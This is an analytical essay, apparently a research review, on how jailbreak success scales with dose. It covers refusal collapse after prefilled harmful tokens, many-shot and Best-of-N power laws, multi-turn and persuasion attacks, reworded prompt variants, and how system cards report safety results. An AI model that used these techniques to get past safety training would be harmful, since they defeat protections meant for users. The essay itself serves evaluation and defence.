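The pattern persists in models from 2025. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also found that attack success rises significantly with the number of tokens already written. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested several open model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, on harmful requests from AdvBench. Refusal fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed some late or unusually worded refusals.

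*Any-Depth Alignment* reports that with 500 tokens of a harmful answer in place, the original Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time, and a version with deeper training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the dataset. The paper argues that deeper training merely moves the point of failure further into the answer, but these results are somewhat better than that implies. Qi's training examples went up to only 100 tokens, so if the Gemma version was trained similarly, its protection extended partially to five times the length covered in training.

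A model that has stopped refusing may still detect that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* trained simple classifiers on models' activations partway through an answer. At the last token written, harmful and harmless answers became harder to tell apart as the answer grew. The researchers then inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. At that marker, the classifiers improved as the answer grew, and their accuracy exceeded 99.5%. Some of this improvement must come from having more harmful text to read, and a classifier can pick up information that the model itself never uses. But inserting the marker also restored refusals in many models, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 tokens. So the models could still use the information, and the drop in refusals did not mean they had stopped recognizing harm.

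Qi and colleagues attribute shallow safety training to the training data. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. Later papers attribute the problem to the learning process. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proves that once the first tokens commit the model to a refusal, the model's tendency to stay consistent leaves training little to correct at later positions, whatever objective the developer uses. These explanations are compatible, and under all of them a developer can get deeper refusals by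 training on answers that start with harmful content and then refuse.

Three methods from 2026 change where the effect of training lies.

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of a harmful answer is after safety training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction in log probability was 3.3 with its baseline method and 9.0 with staged training. The first figure already makes a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely, so even the baseline was not purely shallow.
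- *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment and then a decision before it answers. The difference that training makes spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards, so the decisive point still exists but no longer coincides with the opening words of a refusal.
- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models and reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout responses to safety-related prompts, while remaining low on general ones.

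The steep early rise therefore comes from how developers have trained models, and need not appear in future ones. Many-shot curves for these models would also be worth measuring, because if harmful examples work mainly by changing how an answer begins, deeper training should flatten those curves too.

### What a curve can identify

A gradual change inside a model and a sudden one can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose that an internal refusal score starts at 10, that each harmful example lowers it by 0.1, and that the model complies once the score falls below a threshold. The threshold differs between requests and averages 5. Alternatively, suppose that the score stays constant until the number of examples reaches a switching point, where the model changes abruptly from refusal to compliance. The switching point also differs between requests and averages 50 examples. If the thresholds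 and switching points follow logistic distributions with matching spreads, both mechanisms give a success rate of 12% at 40 examples, 50% at 50 and 88% at 60. They also agree at every other dose, so no amount of behavioural data of this kind could distinguish them.

Researchers can use activations to distinguish a gradual change from a switch if they follow individual requests. In a gradual change, each request passes through intermediate states, while in a switch, each request is in one of two states and only the proportion in each state changes. The average activation moves smoothly in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The intermediate clusters that Chen and colleagues describe favour a gradual change, but the two groups of internal states that the posterior-reweighting study found in Qwen3-VL-8B favour a switch. The two studies used different models and prompts, and each answer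 may be right in some settings.

Attacks with similar success rates can also have different effects inside the model. *HARC* (2026) separates a direction for harmfulness, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, from a direction for refusal. Of the three attacks it examines, one suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, another suppressed harmfulness while refusal stayed active, and the third suppressed both. In the first two, both signals were strong once the model was writing its answer, but this was too late to change the outcome. A developer would want to fix these failures in different ways but couldn't tell them apart from an attack success curve.

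Some curve shapes rule out particular mechanisms. If context only pushed a refusal score down towards fixed thresholds, attack success could never fall as the dose rose, so the non-monotonic curves of Kim and colleagues need at least one more process. To learn more, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. They could repeat the experiment of Zhang and colleagues on many-shot prompts, adding the refusal direction back after 16, 64 and 256 harmful examples and measuring how much of it restores the original refusal rate. If the examples work by moving the activations along that direction, the amount needed should grow with the number of examples and match the distance moved. If it doesn't, or if refusal returns only at amounts that make the model refuse harmless requests too, the examples work in some other way.

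## Repeated attempts and power laws produced by averaging

An attacker whose request fails can try again. Fresh attempts add no context, yet success sometimes rises with the number of attempts, following a power law like the one for many-shot jailbreaking. The number of attempts is a useful second kind of dose because its curves show what shapes can appear without in-context learning.

### The Best-of-N curve

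The best-known measurements date from 2024. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, John Hughes and colleagues sent 159 harmful requests to each model in up to 10,000 randomly varied versions. They counted a request as a success if any version worked, and people reviewed the responses that a classifier had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, with 41% within 100 varied attempts and with 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%. The researchers fitted the formula

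−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts. This is the many-shot power law without a floor, with −log(ASR) in place of NLL. A line through the last two Claude results has a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while a varied a lot.

An ASR over many attempts is a weaker kind of success than an ASR for single responses. A prompt that had succeeded once worked only about 20% of the time when sent again. The two kinds of dose, repeated attempts and examples in the prompt, also reinforce each other. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding many-shot examples cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% ASR from 6,000 to 274.

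Some of the curves levelled off at high N, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to their procedure. They stopped attacking a request once the classifier reported a success. If a person later overruled the classifier, the request counted as a failure without receiving its remaining attempts, so this kind of plateau is not evidence about the model's refusals.

### How averaging produces a power law

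A power law is surprising for independent attempts. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. With p = 50%, this probability is 0.2% after 9 attempts and about 10^(−30) after 99. When failure is rare, the negative log of the attack success rate, −log(ASR), is almost equal to the failure rate, so it should fall exponentially too.

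*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, resolves the puzzle by pointing out that requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the requests. The average failure rate after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

If each request has its own probability p of being broken on any one attempt, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the expected share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is 1/(k+1). That is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99, which is approximately a power law with an exponent of 1. The average p is 50%, and each request's own chance of remaining unbroken still falls exponentially. The overall share falls more slowly because most requests still unbroken after k attempts have p below roughly 1/k, and such requests make up about 1/k of the total.

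Other distributions of p across requests give other exponents. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). When b is below 1, the density rises as p approaches zero. If b is 0.28, the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^0.28, so about half as many requests have p below 0.01% as below 0.1%.

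The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data. Every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no cluster of requests with a near-zero chance of success per attempt, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of requests. Removing the most resistant requests from a benchmark would make the same model's curve steeper.

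### The dispute over the far end of the curve

Two groups disagreed in 2026 about what happens after many attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived two formulas for the failure rate after k attempts:

- with a weak attack, or none: failure ≈ C k^(−ν)
- with a strong attack: failure ≈ C k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

The constant ν is the exponent of the power law, and μ depends on the most resistant requests. If some requests have a success probability p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. A strong attack gives every request a success probability of at least p_min > 0, so μ = −log(1 − p_min) and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

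Halder and colleagues added automatically optimised text to harmful requests sent to Llama and OLMo models. This changed the curve over attempts from a power law to something close to an exponential. A stronger OpenAI model still followed a power law under the attack. Their theoretical model of text generation, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, produces both formulas. According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, short added text corresponds to the power law and long added text to the exponential. If so, a larger dose of context could change the shape of the curve.

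In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli disputes both the power law and this explanation of the exponential. In Biroli's model, each request has a barrier E, and an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E). The barriers follow roughly a normal distribution across requests, so

failure after N attempts ≈ average over requests of exp(−N e^(−E))

If the barriers are normally distributed, there are too few extremely resistant requests to produce a power law. The exponent instead keeps rising, roughly in proportion to log N once N is large.

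Biroli sent 400 harmful requests to small open models, with 10,000 attempts per request. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Some drift would occur even under a true power law. In the example with failure 1/(k + 1), the local exponent is k/(k + 1), which is 0.67 at 2 attempts and 0.99 at 99. The lack of a plateau is therefore better evidence against a power law than the drift is.

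At higher doses the failure rate did fall exponentially, but Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests. Once only the hardest request is left, the average failure rate is that request's failure rate, which falls exponentially, divided by the number of requests.

A made-up example shows how similar the two explanations look. The table gives the average failure rate for an unlimited supply of requests with p spread evenly from 0% to 100%, for the same supply with a minimum p of 1%, and for a test set of 100 requests with p at 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%.

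| Attempts | No minimum | Minimum of 1% | Only 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.37% | 0.96% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.000004% | 0.0067% |

The last two columns both end in an exponential. The attack causes this in the column with a minimum, and the size of the test set causes it in the column with 100 requests.

The contrast that Halder and colleagues found between weak and strong attacks doesn't settle whether there is a real minimum. A stronger attack breaks the hardest request in a finite set sooner, so it would bring Biroli's exponential into the measured range even without a minimum. Biroli's best evidence comes from random subsets of the 400 requests. The larger the subset, the more attempts it took before the curve became exponential, as the finite-set explanation predicts. But this evidence comes from Biroli's own attack, and a different attack might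 still create a real minimum.

Running Halder's strong attacks on much larger sets of similar requests would show whether the fitted μ comes from the attack or from the size of the set. If the attack gives every request at least a 1% chance of success, μ should stay near 0.01 whether the set has 100 requests or 10,000. If the size of the set is responsible, μ should shrink as the set grows, because a larger set contains harder requests.

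But the judge would have to be extremely accurate, because a false-positive rate of 1% would create an apparent minimum of 1%. This concern also applies to Biroli's data. In a blind human audit, only 14% of the responses that his main judge flagged on one model were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. With the stricter judge, his fitted formula predicts that the curve for that model becomes exponential only at around 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the data.

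Biroli's fits also suggest that safety training raises the barriers to breaking a model and makes them vary more between requests. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning broke on about half of the attempts for a typical request, and all requests were about equally difficult. The instruction-tuned version had much higher barriers, with a spread more than five times as wide. A wide spread leaves some requests easy to break but makes others very hard, so the curve rises early and then flattens. Because Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack for each model, training may not account for the whole difference.

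### Forecasting from a few attempts

Testing each request thousands of times is expensive, so researchers try to predict high-dose results from low-dose ones. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR on text requests at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models that ended with a high ASR.

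Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, needed only 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000. They assumed that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimated its constant α from the number of successes for each request. The forecast from n attempts to N is then

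1 − ASR at N ≈ (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the failure rate halves from 40% to 20% at 1,000 attempts, and the forecast is an ASR of 80%. A larger α means that risk grows faster with more attempts. (The paper states the reverse at one point, but its formula is clear.)

Across three attacks, two models and two judges, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the simpler method of using each request's observed success rate. The simpler method's weakness is that it estimates p as zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so forecasts that further attempts will never succeed. If the request's true p is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no successes is 90% over 100 attempts but only 37% over 1,000.

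Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower ASR than another on a single attempt but a higher ASR by 15 attempts. A developer who ranked them by single attempts would have worried more about the attack that was less successful over 15.

The forecasts become less reliable further out. Biroli fitted several formulas to 100 attempts and compared their predictions with failure rates at up to 10,000 attempts. His own formula was typically within a factor of 1.2, whichever judge he used. The Beta distribution was off by up to a factor of about 2, and a plain power law by up to a factor of 20. On one model, his formula and the Beta distribution were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so the choice between them matters mainly for estimating very rare failures.

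A single Beta distribution also fails when requests fall into two groups. *Depth, Not Breadth* found some requests that broke on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely did, with many that never broke in 100 attempts. The paper therefore assigned a share of the requests a success probability of exactly zero. If that share is 30%, the forecast success rate can never exceed 70%, however many attempts the attacker makes. But 100 attempts can't distinguish a success probability of zero from one of 0.1%, so the plateau is partly an assumption.

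*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another formula, a saturating exponential in the attacker's computing resources. If attempts were independent, averaging across requests would produce this shape when attacks never succeeded on some requests and all the others were equally difficult. Real requests vary more in difficulty, though the formula may still be a good approximation over a limited range.

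### Sharp switches behind a smooth average

The same averaging can hide sharp switches in curves over context, as in the earlier example of yes-or-no questions at temperature 0. If each request switches from refusal to compliance at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 shots, the average success rate is 33% at 10 shots and 67% at 100.

A model that becomes gradually more compliant on every request could produce the same curve as one that switches from refusing to complying at a different threshold for each request. At 10 shots, the gradual model would comply with each request about a third of the time, while the threshold model would always comply with about a third of the requests and never with the rest. With one response per request, the two models would be indistinguishable. With 20 responses per request, the threshold model would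 comply either 0 or 20 times, while the gradual model would usually comply between 3 and 11 times. Researchers therefore need to sample each request repeatedly at each dose and publish the results for individual requests.

If a model switches sharply from refusing to complying on each request, a developer can look for the requests with low thresholds and train on them. If compliance rises gradually on every request, a few extra training examples are less likely to help.

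Averages can also combine topics on which a model behaves in opposite ways. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, had one model spend five turns trying to persuade a target model to write an essay against scientific or historical consensus. As the target, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the essay in 51% of conversations. But it wrote one for creationism in all 30 conversations on that topic and never wrote one denying the Holocaust. Some of the low rates on the most sensitive topics arose because the persuading model declined to argue, so they may overstate the target's resistance.

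Averaging could affect how we interpret the slope of an NLL curve. Suppose the NLL of each harmful answer falls exponentially with the number of shots n, as C e^(−rn), and the rate r is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across requests. The average NLL is C(1 − e^(−n))/n, which is close to C/n after a few shots. That is a power law, although no single request follows one. Now suppose safety training halves every r, so the model learns from harmful shots half as fast. At high doses the average becomes about 2C/n, which on log-log axes is a higher line with the same slope.

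In this example, slower learning on every request looks like a change in the intercept. So although Anil and colleagues found that training left the slope of the many-shot curve unchanged, training may still have changed how quickly the model learned about individual requests. No published data show whether the NLL of single requests falls exponentially, but researchers who have computed an average NLL already have the numbers to check.

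### Turns as a dose

Each conversation turn increases both kinds of dose, because it adds context and gives the attacker another attempt. If every turn had an independent 10% chance of success and context had no effect, attacks would succeed in 41% of conversations within five turns. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) points out that a cumulative success rate can never fall, so a rising curve over turns is not evidence that the model's refusals are weakening.

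The success rate for each turn can mislead in the opposite direction, because only the more resistant requests reach the later turns. If context has no effect and p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, half the requests succeed on the first turn, a third of the remainder on the second, and a quarter of what is then left on the third. The model therefore seems to become more cautious.

Comparing long conversations with short ones can also mislead. In the 7,525 conversations of *PsychoPass* (2026), every failed attack ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average, so longer conversations would look safer.

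The number of tries accounts for a large part of some published results. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks, first with up to 50 exchanges, then with at most 10 exchanges, no restarts and limited retries. The table gives the results for GPT-5. In the last column, an attack counted as successful only if three judges agreed that it had worked.

| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | At most 10 exchanges | Up to 50, three judges agree |
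|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% |

Allowing fewer tries lowered the success rates of three attacks by 20 to 35 percentage points but hardly changed Crescendo's. The Foot-In-The-Door attack's rate also fell only slightly, but most of its successes disappeared when three judges had to agree.

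Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, separated context from search more directly. They took successful conversations, removed the attacker's earliest messages and replayed the rest in a new conversation, with new replies from the model. For conversations of three or more turns, the last half of the messages was enough on average to make the same progress. The earlier messages may have helped the attacker discover what to ask, but they did not need to be in the model's context. The remaining half did matter, so these attacks are more than a series of independent tries. The estimate of one half may be somewhat low, because the researchers looked for the shortest sequence that worked, and trying several short sequences increases the chance that one succeeds by luck.

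More history could hinder an attack. Wei and colleagues continued failed attacks from their most promising turn, either with the full history up to that turn or with only the part needed to recover the progress. For X-Teaming, the average gain across six models was 10.5 percentage points with the full history and 17.4 with the shortened one. Finding the shortened history takes extra queries, which would offset part of this advantage.

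Earlier refusals may be one reason a long history hinders an attack. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, argues that a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier refusals. To remove this effect, Cai erased the model's memory after every turn while the attacker kept its own. The simplest strategy got DeepSeek-Chat to state a chosen falsehood on 48 of 50 factual questions within eight tries. Repeated fresh attempts can therefore succeed without accumulated context, but Cai did not run the same attacks on a model that kept its history, and giving false answers to trivia questions is different from complying with harmful requests.

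Other comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks have produced conflicting results. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), the better method depended on the task and the model. In *ChatInject* (2025), which studies instructions hidden from an agent's user, success varied little with the number of dialogue turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed only one attempt per dialogue and still found multi-turn attacks more successful than single prompts with the same aims, which is better evidence that context itself matters. But it used different requests for dialogues with different numbers of turns, so its results don't form a dose-response curve.

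To measure the effect of conversation length separately from that of repeated attempts, researchers could write conversations of different lengths in advance and end each with the same request. They would score only the reply to that request, so each conversation would count as one attempt regardless of length. They could then try the same request in new conversations, as many times as there are turns in a multi-turn test, to see how much of the usual rise in attack success over turns comes from repeated attempts.

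## Whether safety evaluations should report curves

Developers already collect much of the data needed for a dose-response curve, but they tend to publish only one or a few points.

### What developers report now

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is one of the more detailed. The table gives an example of each form the card's safety results take.

| Test | What the card reports | Result |
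|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | One rate with a margin of error | 94.67% ± 0.73% harmless responses |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm | Share that the model handled appropriately throughout | 60% ± 14% |
| Prompt injection, fixed set of attacks | Chance of success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% |
| Prompt injection in coding, trained attacker | Share of attempts that succeed, and scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 9.26%, 31 of 40 |
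| Attacks by outside experts on cybersecurity safeguards | Time and requests spent | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests, with no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |

None of these results shows how attack success changes with the amount of adversarial context, although the experts who reviewed the transcripts noted that the model sometimes relaxed limits it had set earlier in long conversations. Judging by Mowshowitz's review, the November card for Fable 5.2 has the same main safety sections.

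For Fable 5.1, the success rates for 10 and 15 attempts add almost nothing to the rate for one, although the three together look like a short curve. They come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. If every run had that chance independently, attackers would succeed 0.7% of the time within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15, which are exactly the published figures. For the older Fable 5, the same calculation from its single-attempt rate of 0.6% gives 5.8% and 8.6%, but the card's figures are 4.9% and 6.5%. Some scenarios were probably easier to break than others, which the single-attempt rate alone could not show.

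OpenAI reports a single refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, 91.5% on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says in its safety overview that Astra is more robust "including across longer trajectories", meaning longer runs of messages and actions. Trajectory length is a dose, so a curve of refusal rate against length for each model would let readers judge how large the improvement is.

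Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter stops one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". This is less reassuring if an attacker can try many times, because even a 1% chance of success per try adds up quickly.

Academic comparisons often fix the dose as well. Nguyen and colleagues included an attack that puts 20 harmful example exchanges in the prompt, and tested no other number. According to their language-model judge, the attack succeeded on 22 of 50 requests to Vicuna-7B, 1 of 50 to Qwen3-8B and none to Llama 2-7B. Testing a single dose can't show whether the last two models would resist at any dose or comply at 50 examples.

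### The precedent in adversarial machine learning

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers and spam filters faced the same question earlier. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, recommends security evaluation curves, which plot a system's performance against the strength of the attack. For a spam filter, the strength might be the number of words a spammer may change, and for an image classifier it is usually the size of the perturbation, such as the largest change allowed to any pixel. The curve shows whether performance falls gradually or collapses. Two systems that are equally accurate without an attack can differ greatly under one.

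Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave similar advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and also used the curve to test the attack itself. A larger perturbation budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows. With a large enough budget, the attacker can replace the image with something unrecognisable, and no classifier should then do better than guessing. If accuracy levels off well above chance, the attack has probably failed for a technical reason, and the defence has not been tested properly.

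Such failures were common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making it hard for the attack to compute which way to change the image, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The paper lists several warning signs of this problem, including attacks that don't reach 100% success with an unlimited budget and success that stops rising as the budget grows. Measuring accuracy at only one small perturbation can't show either sign.

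These checks need adjusting for language models, because a 256-shot attack doesn't include the 16-shot attack. The prompt is different, and the model may refuse the longer one. A fall in success therefore doesn't prove that the test is faulty. But an attacker who can fit 256 shots in the prompt can also use 16, so an evaluator should plot both success at each exact dose and success at any dose up to that one. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B complied with 49% of requests at 2 shots and none at 16 under the role instruction. The second curve would stay at 49% or higher, which better describes the risk.

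A plateau is also harder to interpret for a language model than for an image classifier. A language model that levels off at 40% may be resisting the remaining requests, or the attack may have stopped working properly, for example because the model has lost track of the request.

### What a curve adds

Two models can look similar at one dose and different at another. In Anthropic's coding test, the trained attacker broke 31 of 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 27 of 40 on Opus 5 within 200 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it succeeded on 9.26% of individual attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5 (with extended reasoning). Opus 5 was therefore much harder to break for an attacker who expects to be caught after a few tries.

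Rankings of attacks can also reverse. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B under their original settings, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request led one based on nested fictional scenes by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five responses per request, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. They also changed how the rewording attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

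Curves would make it easier to see what changed between releases. The 59% and 91.5% refusal rates for OpenAI's models imply that the log odds of not refusing fell by about 2. If training only moved the curve's starting point, the same shift should apply at every dose, so at a dose where GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 95% of requests, GPT-6 Astra would still fail to refuse about 72%. If training also reduced the effect of each extra piece of context, Astra could fail much less often at that dose. The two published rates are compatible with either explanation, but the difference would matter a great deal to anyone deploying the model in long conversations.

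Curves also give developers some ability to forecast. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict attack success rates at 1,000, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points. Researchers disagree about how far such forecasts can be trusted beyond the tested range.

In some cases, a developer could publish a curve without running anything new. Gray Swan's attacker made 200 attempts on each coding scenario. If s of them succeeded, and the order of the attempts doesn't matter, an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

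1 − C(200 − s, k) / C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a scenario with 5 successes, the estimate is 2.5% for one attempt, 23% for 10 attempts and 100% for 200. Averaging these estimates over the 40 scenarios would give the whole curve from 1 to 200 attempts. The card reports only its two ends.

### Refused prompts with close variants that succeed

Evaluators can also learn more by varying a request slightly than by recording one refusal. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) made 25 variants of each of about 65 harmful prompts that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused. The variants gave the model a role, made the request hypothetical, or changed the amount of detail requested. Heverin then read the responses and coded each as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

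| Model | Variants not refused | Prompts with at least one variant not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 31.8% |

Both columns describe the same responses, but failures look rare in one and common in the other. A developer who tested each prompt once, in its original form, would have reported no failures.

The gap between the columns is smaller than it would be if failures were spread evenly. If every variant had an independent 4.4% chance of getting past GPT-4o's refusal, about 67% of prompts would have had at least one success among 25 variants. The actual figure was 27.7%, so the failures were concentrated on 18 prompts, with about four each. The request's content mattered more than its wording. GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 24% of variants that asked for ransomware text, such as a ransom note, but refused every variant that asked for malware code.

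The experiment has several weaknesses. Heverin checked that each original prompt led to a refusal but reports no repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, so random sampling may explain some of the successes attributed to the new wording. Some variants also asked for only a high-level or conceptual description, and a model may be right to answer a milder question. Both models are old, and one person did the coding for what Heverin calls an exploratory study. The experiment still shows why per-request results are worth publishing. The overall rate of 4.4% could reflect 65 slightly unreliable refusals or a few very unreliable ones, and a developer would respond differently to each.

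A refusal that holds against all 25 variants tested does not establish that the refusal is stable. If each variant had an 11% chance of breaking it, all 25 would still fail about 5% of the time.

### How precise each point is

Many jailbreak experiments test about 50 requests at each dose. If 25 succeed, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. If none succeed, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because a rate of 5.8% would produce 50 failures in a row 5% of the time. (A two-sided 95% interval puts the limit at 7.1%.)

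| Requests per dose | Margin at a 50% success rate | Upper limit after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 13.9 points | 5.8% |
| 200 | ± 6.9 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 points | 0.3% |

Comparing two doses is harder than estimating either one. With a separate set of 50 requests at each dose and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points. Using the same requests at both doses reduces it to about 14 points if the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. Even then, a drop from 55% to 45% would be weak evidence that extra context made the model safer.

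A researcher who looks for a dip of this kind on a flat stretch of a curve will almost always find one. Suppose the true success rate is the same at five doses. Ignoring ties, the five measured rates are equally likely to come out in any order, so the chance that each rate is higher than the one before is 1 in 120.

When attack success rates are low, sampling error can make a gradual rise look like a threshold. If the true rate rises from 0.5% to 1% to 2% over three doses, tests of 50 requests per dose have a 17% chance of recording zero successes at all three. The model would appear to resist completely up to some dose and then fail, when its resistance had been declining from the start.

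Telling a plateau from a continued rise also takes more data than most studies have. To detect a rise from 55% to 69% with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 185 different requests at each dose. Very large changes can be detected with fewer. Llama-3.1-70B's jump from 4% to 85% between 256 and 512 shots is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 requests.

Sampling error affects forecasts most. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests at 32 shots and 20% at 64, with 50 requests tested at each dose, and that the log odds of success rise by the same amount with every doubling. Extending the line predicts 56% at 256 shots, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 95%. With 1,000 requests at each dose, it narrows to between 40% and 70%. Both intervals assume that the log odds keep rising at this rate, so the real uncertainty is greater.

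Sampling each request several times is a partial substitute for using more requests. With R requests and S responses to each, the variance of the measured rate is approximately

p(1 − p)/(RS) × [1 + (S − 1)ρ]

where p is the success rate and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same request. If ρ is 0.5, five responses to each of 200 requests are worth about as much as single responses to 333 requests, although they cost as much as 1,000. The repeated responses are still useful, because they show whether individual requests switch sharply or change gradually.

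Published system cards have the same problem with small samples. The rate of appropriate responses in conversations about self-harm was 60% ± 14% for Fable 5.1 and 54% ± 14% for Mythos 5. If those are 95% intervals, they are about as wide as 50 independent conversations would give, and they overlap too much to rank the two models. In the coding test, the attacker broke 4 of 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning when a prompt-injection filter was off, and 7 when it was on. That increase is more likely due to chance than to the filter making the model less safe.

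### Objections to reporting curves

Curves for many-shot attacks cost less than one might expect, which weakens the most obvious objection to reporting them. If the doses double from 1 shot to 256, the prompts contain 511 shots in total, so all nine doses use less than twice as much text as the highest dose alone. At about 340 tokens per shot, the average in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts, testing 500 requests at every dose would take about 87 million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the prompts for the whole curve would cost about $700, not counting the responses and the judge. Sampling five responses per request would raise this to about $3,500, or less if the provider discounts repeated text.

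Expert attacks are far more expensive, and nobody can run them at every dose. Red teams could instead log when each break happened. The share of tasks still unbroken after 1, 10 and 50 hours would form a curve, and the only extra work would be keeping the log.

A more serious worry is that readers will extend a curve beyond the tested doses. Llama-3.1-70B's success rates from 16 to 256 shots did not predict what happened at 512. Reporting a single rate has the same problem, because someone who reads that a model complies with 1% of harmful requests will probably assume a similar rate in longer conversations, which is an even cruder extrapolation. Evaluators could remove much of the risk by stating the tested range prominently and testing up to the longest context the product accepts.

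Each curve also covers only one family of attacks. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's fixed set of prompt injections, where 1.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts compared with 4.8% for Opus 5, but it did worse against the trained attacker. A developer could publish a many-shot curve that makes a model look safe even though a simple role-play gets past its safety training. Developers should report curves for several families, including at least one in which the attacker adapts to the model, and treat the worst curve as the main result. Anthropic warns in its card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

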